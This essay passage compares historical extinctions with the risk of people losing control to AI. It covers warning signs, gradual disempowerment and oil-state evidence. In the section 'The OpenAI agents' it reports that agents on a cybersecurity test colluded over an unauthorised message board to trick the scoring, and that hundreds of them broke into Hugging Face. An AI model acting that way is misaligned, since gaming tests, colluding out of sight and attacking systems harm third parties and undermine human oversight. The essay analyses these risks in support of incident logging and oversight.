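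One version of a machine-learning model detected 92% of the approaching tipping points in monthly data but correctly cleared only 20% of the records with no tipping point ahead. Another version correctly cleared 77% of such records but detected only 12% of the tipping points. The study had 44 records with a tipping point ahead and 242 without. With that mix, only about 17% of the first version's alarms would be correct, hardly better than the 15% from picking records at random. The records also came from well-studied lakes with decades of measurements, which is more than anyone had for a declining Ice Age mammal.

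### Signs in the newcomers

In Surovell's simulation, the growth of the human population gives a much earlier warning than the decline of the herd. After about 240 years, the human population has grown tenfold, while the herd is only about 5% smaller. The last animal dies almost 275 years later.

The real cases mostly follow the same order. Farming villages appeared on Madagascar about 300 years before its large-animal populations collapsed. The Pacific fur trade began in earnest in 1743, when sea cows were still plentiful. *Homo sapiens* began using a wider range of African habitats about 70,000 years ago, some 30,000 years before the last Neanderthals died. That was the earliest sign, but Neanderthals in Europe couldn't have known about it.

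Signs among the newcomers also produce false alarms. *Homo sapiens* reached Skhul and Ranis without lasting there, and settled many islands without much visible damage. The simulation also assumes that more people always means more hunting. A better measure compares the newcomers' growth with what the losing side can withstand, as *H*/*M* does for the herd. Similarly, the figure of 123 sea cows killed each year is hard to interpret without the estimate that the population could withstand losing only 17.

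### What would correspond in AI

No count of species translates directly into a measure of AI risk, but some of the processes have plausible counterparts.

| In the historical cases | Possible counterpart | Why it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting grows faster than prey can breed | AI capability grows faster than people's ability to check and restrain it | Oversight is harder to measure than capability |
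| A new way of life lets newcomers multiply | AI does more of the research that produces the next AI | Chips, data or harder problems could slow it |
| Newcomers occupy the land needed for recovery | Companies and governments hand money, energy and decisions to AI | Useful, well-controlled AI would also spread |
| A population fails to recover | People try to take back a task from AI and can't | Nobody finds out until someone tries |

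There is already evidence for the second of these, since METR concluded in November 2026 that AI was probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The fourth is the closest to a loss of control. A company could test for it in advance by taking a task back from its AI for a week and seeing whether its staff can still do it.

People's own condition may be a less useful warning sign, because health, income and economic growth could all improve while people's influence declined. Similarly, a Neanderthal population could have healthy genomes shortly before it disappeared.

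### Loss without a decisive event

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control permanently without any AI attacking or conspiring against them. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and make decisions. In the United States, for example, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

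If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. A company that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to use one system to correct another. Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

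Prosperity would probably hide people's loss of economic power to AI at first. Suppose people start with 60% of total income, and their income grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After 25 years, their income has doubled, but their share of the total has fallen to about 12%. In a more extreme version of the argument, AI eventually outbids people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

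People might keep their power by owning the AI. Shareholders and pensioners already live on wealth that other people's work produces, and an AI that faithfully served its owner could warn of a bad law or organize a vote against it. If everyone had such an AI, people could lose paid work without losing power. Kulveit and his co-authors would reply that competition rewards people who delegate more, and that AI work may become too fast and complex to supervise. That worry is reasonable, but it is less clear why voters and owners who still held power would fail to change the rules as their share shrank.

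Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can also live on income that needs little labour from citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, perhaps because it already had strong institutions. So the incentive Kulveit and his co-authors describe is plausible, but its effect is disputed even in the closest human example.

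The extinctions and the fall in American horse numbers show that a population can lose badly without a decisive event. Unlike moa and horses, however, people would begin with control of all the institutions involved, including property, voting and lawmaking, so the historical cases provide little evidence of how easily people could lose that control.

### The OpenAI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation in August, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined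 the attack.

The cooperation developed quickly, with more than 50 agents posting within a few hours of the first message. Some later sacrificed their own chances on the test to gather information for the rest. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. LessWrong's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* found that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and that at least one judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

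This is good evidence that AI agents can organise themselves on a large scale without permission, and that the separation meant to prevent this had failed. It is not evidence that they wanted power over people, though they could do harm without wanting to, as the moa hunters did. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, and they cooperated towards a narrow goal that the test had given them.

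The investigation can't show how common such behaviour is. It mainly covered one week and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, although Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Nobody can calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally and how hard each company looked for problems.

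### Reading the signs in time

Sea cows couldn't track the number of fur traders, and moa couldn't know that more canoes were coming. The main reason to expect that the outcome could be different with AI is that people can measure its abilities, investigate its failures and decide not to hand over a particular power.

A warning sign is useful only if people act on it in time. If Yakovlev was right, officials noticed the sea cow's decline and banned the hunting, but by then it may have been too late to save the species. The ban on commercial whaling came while many whales were still alive, and it helped. With AI, people would need to act on signs such as faster automated research or unauthorised cooperation between systems while they can still switch the systems off and do the work themselves. That will sometimes mean responding to a false alarm, because if they wait for proof that they are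 losing control, they could run out of time to regain it.

METR makes the more modest proposal that AI companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Such a log would give later investigators a fixed baseline, so they wouldn't have to rely on people's memories of what was normal.
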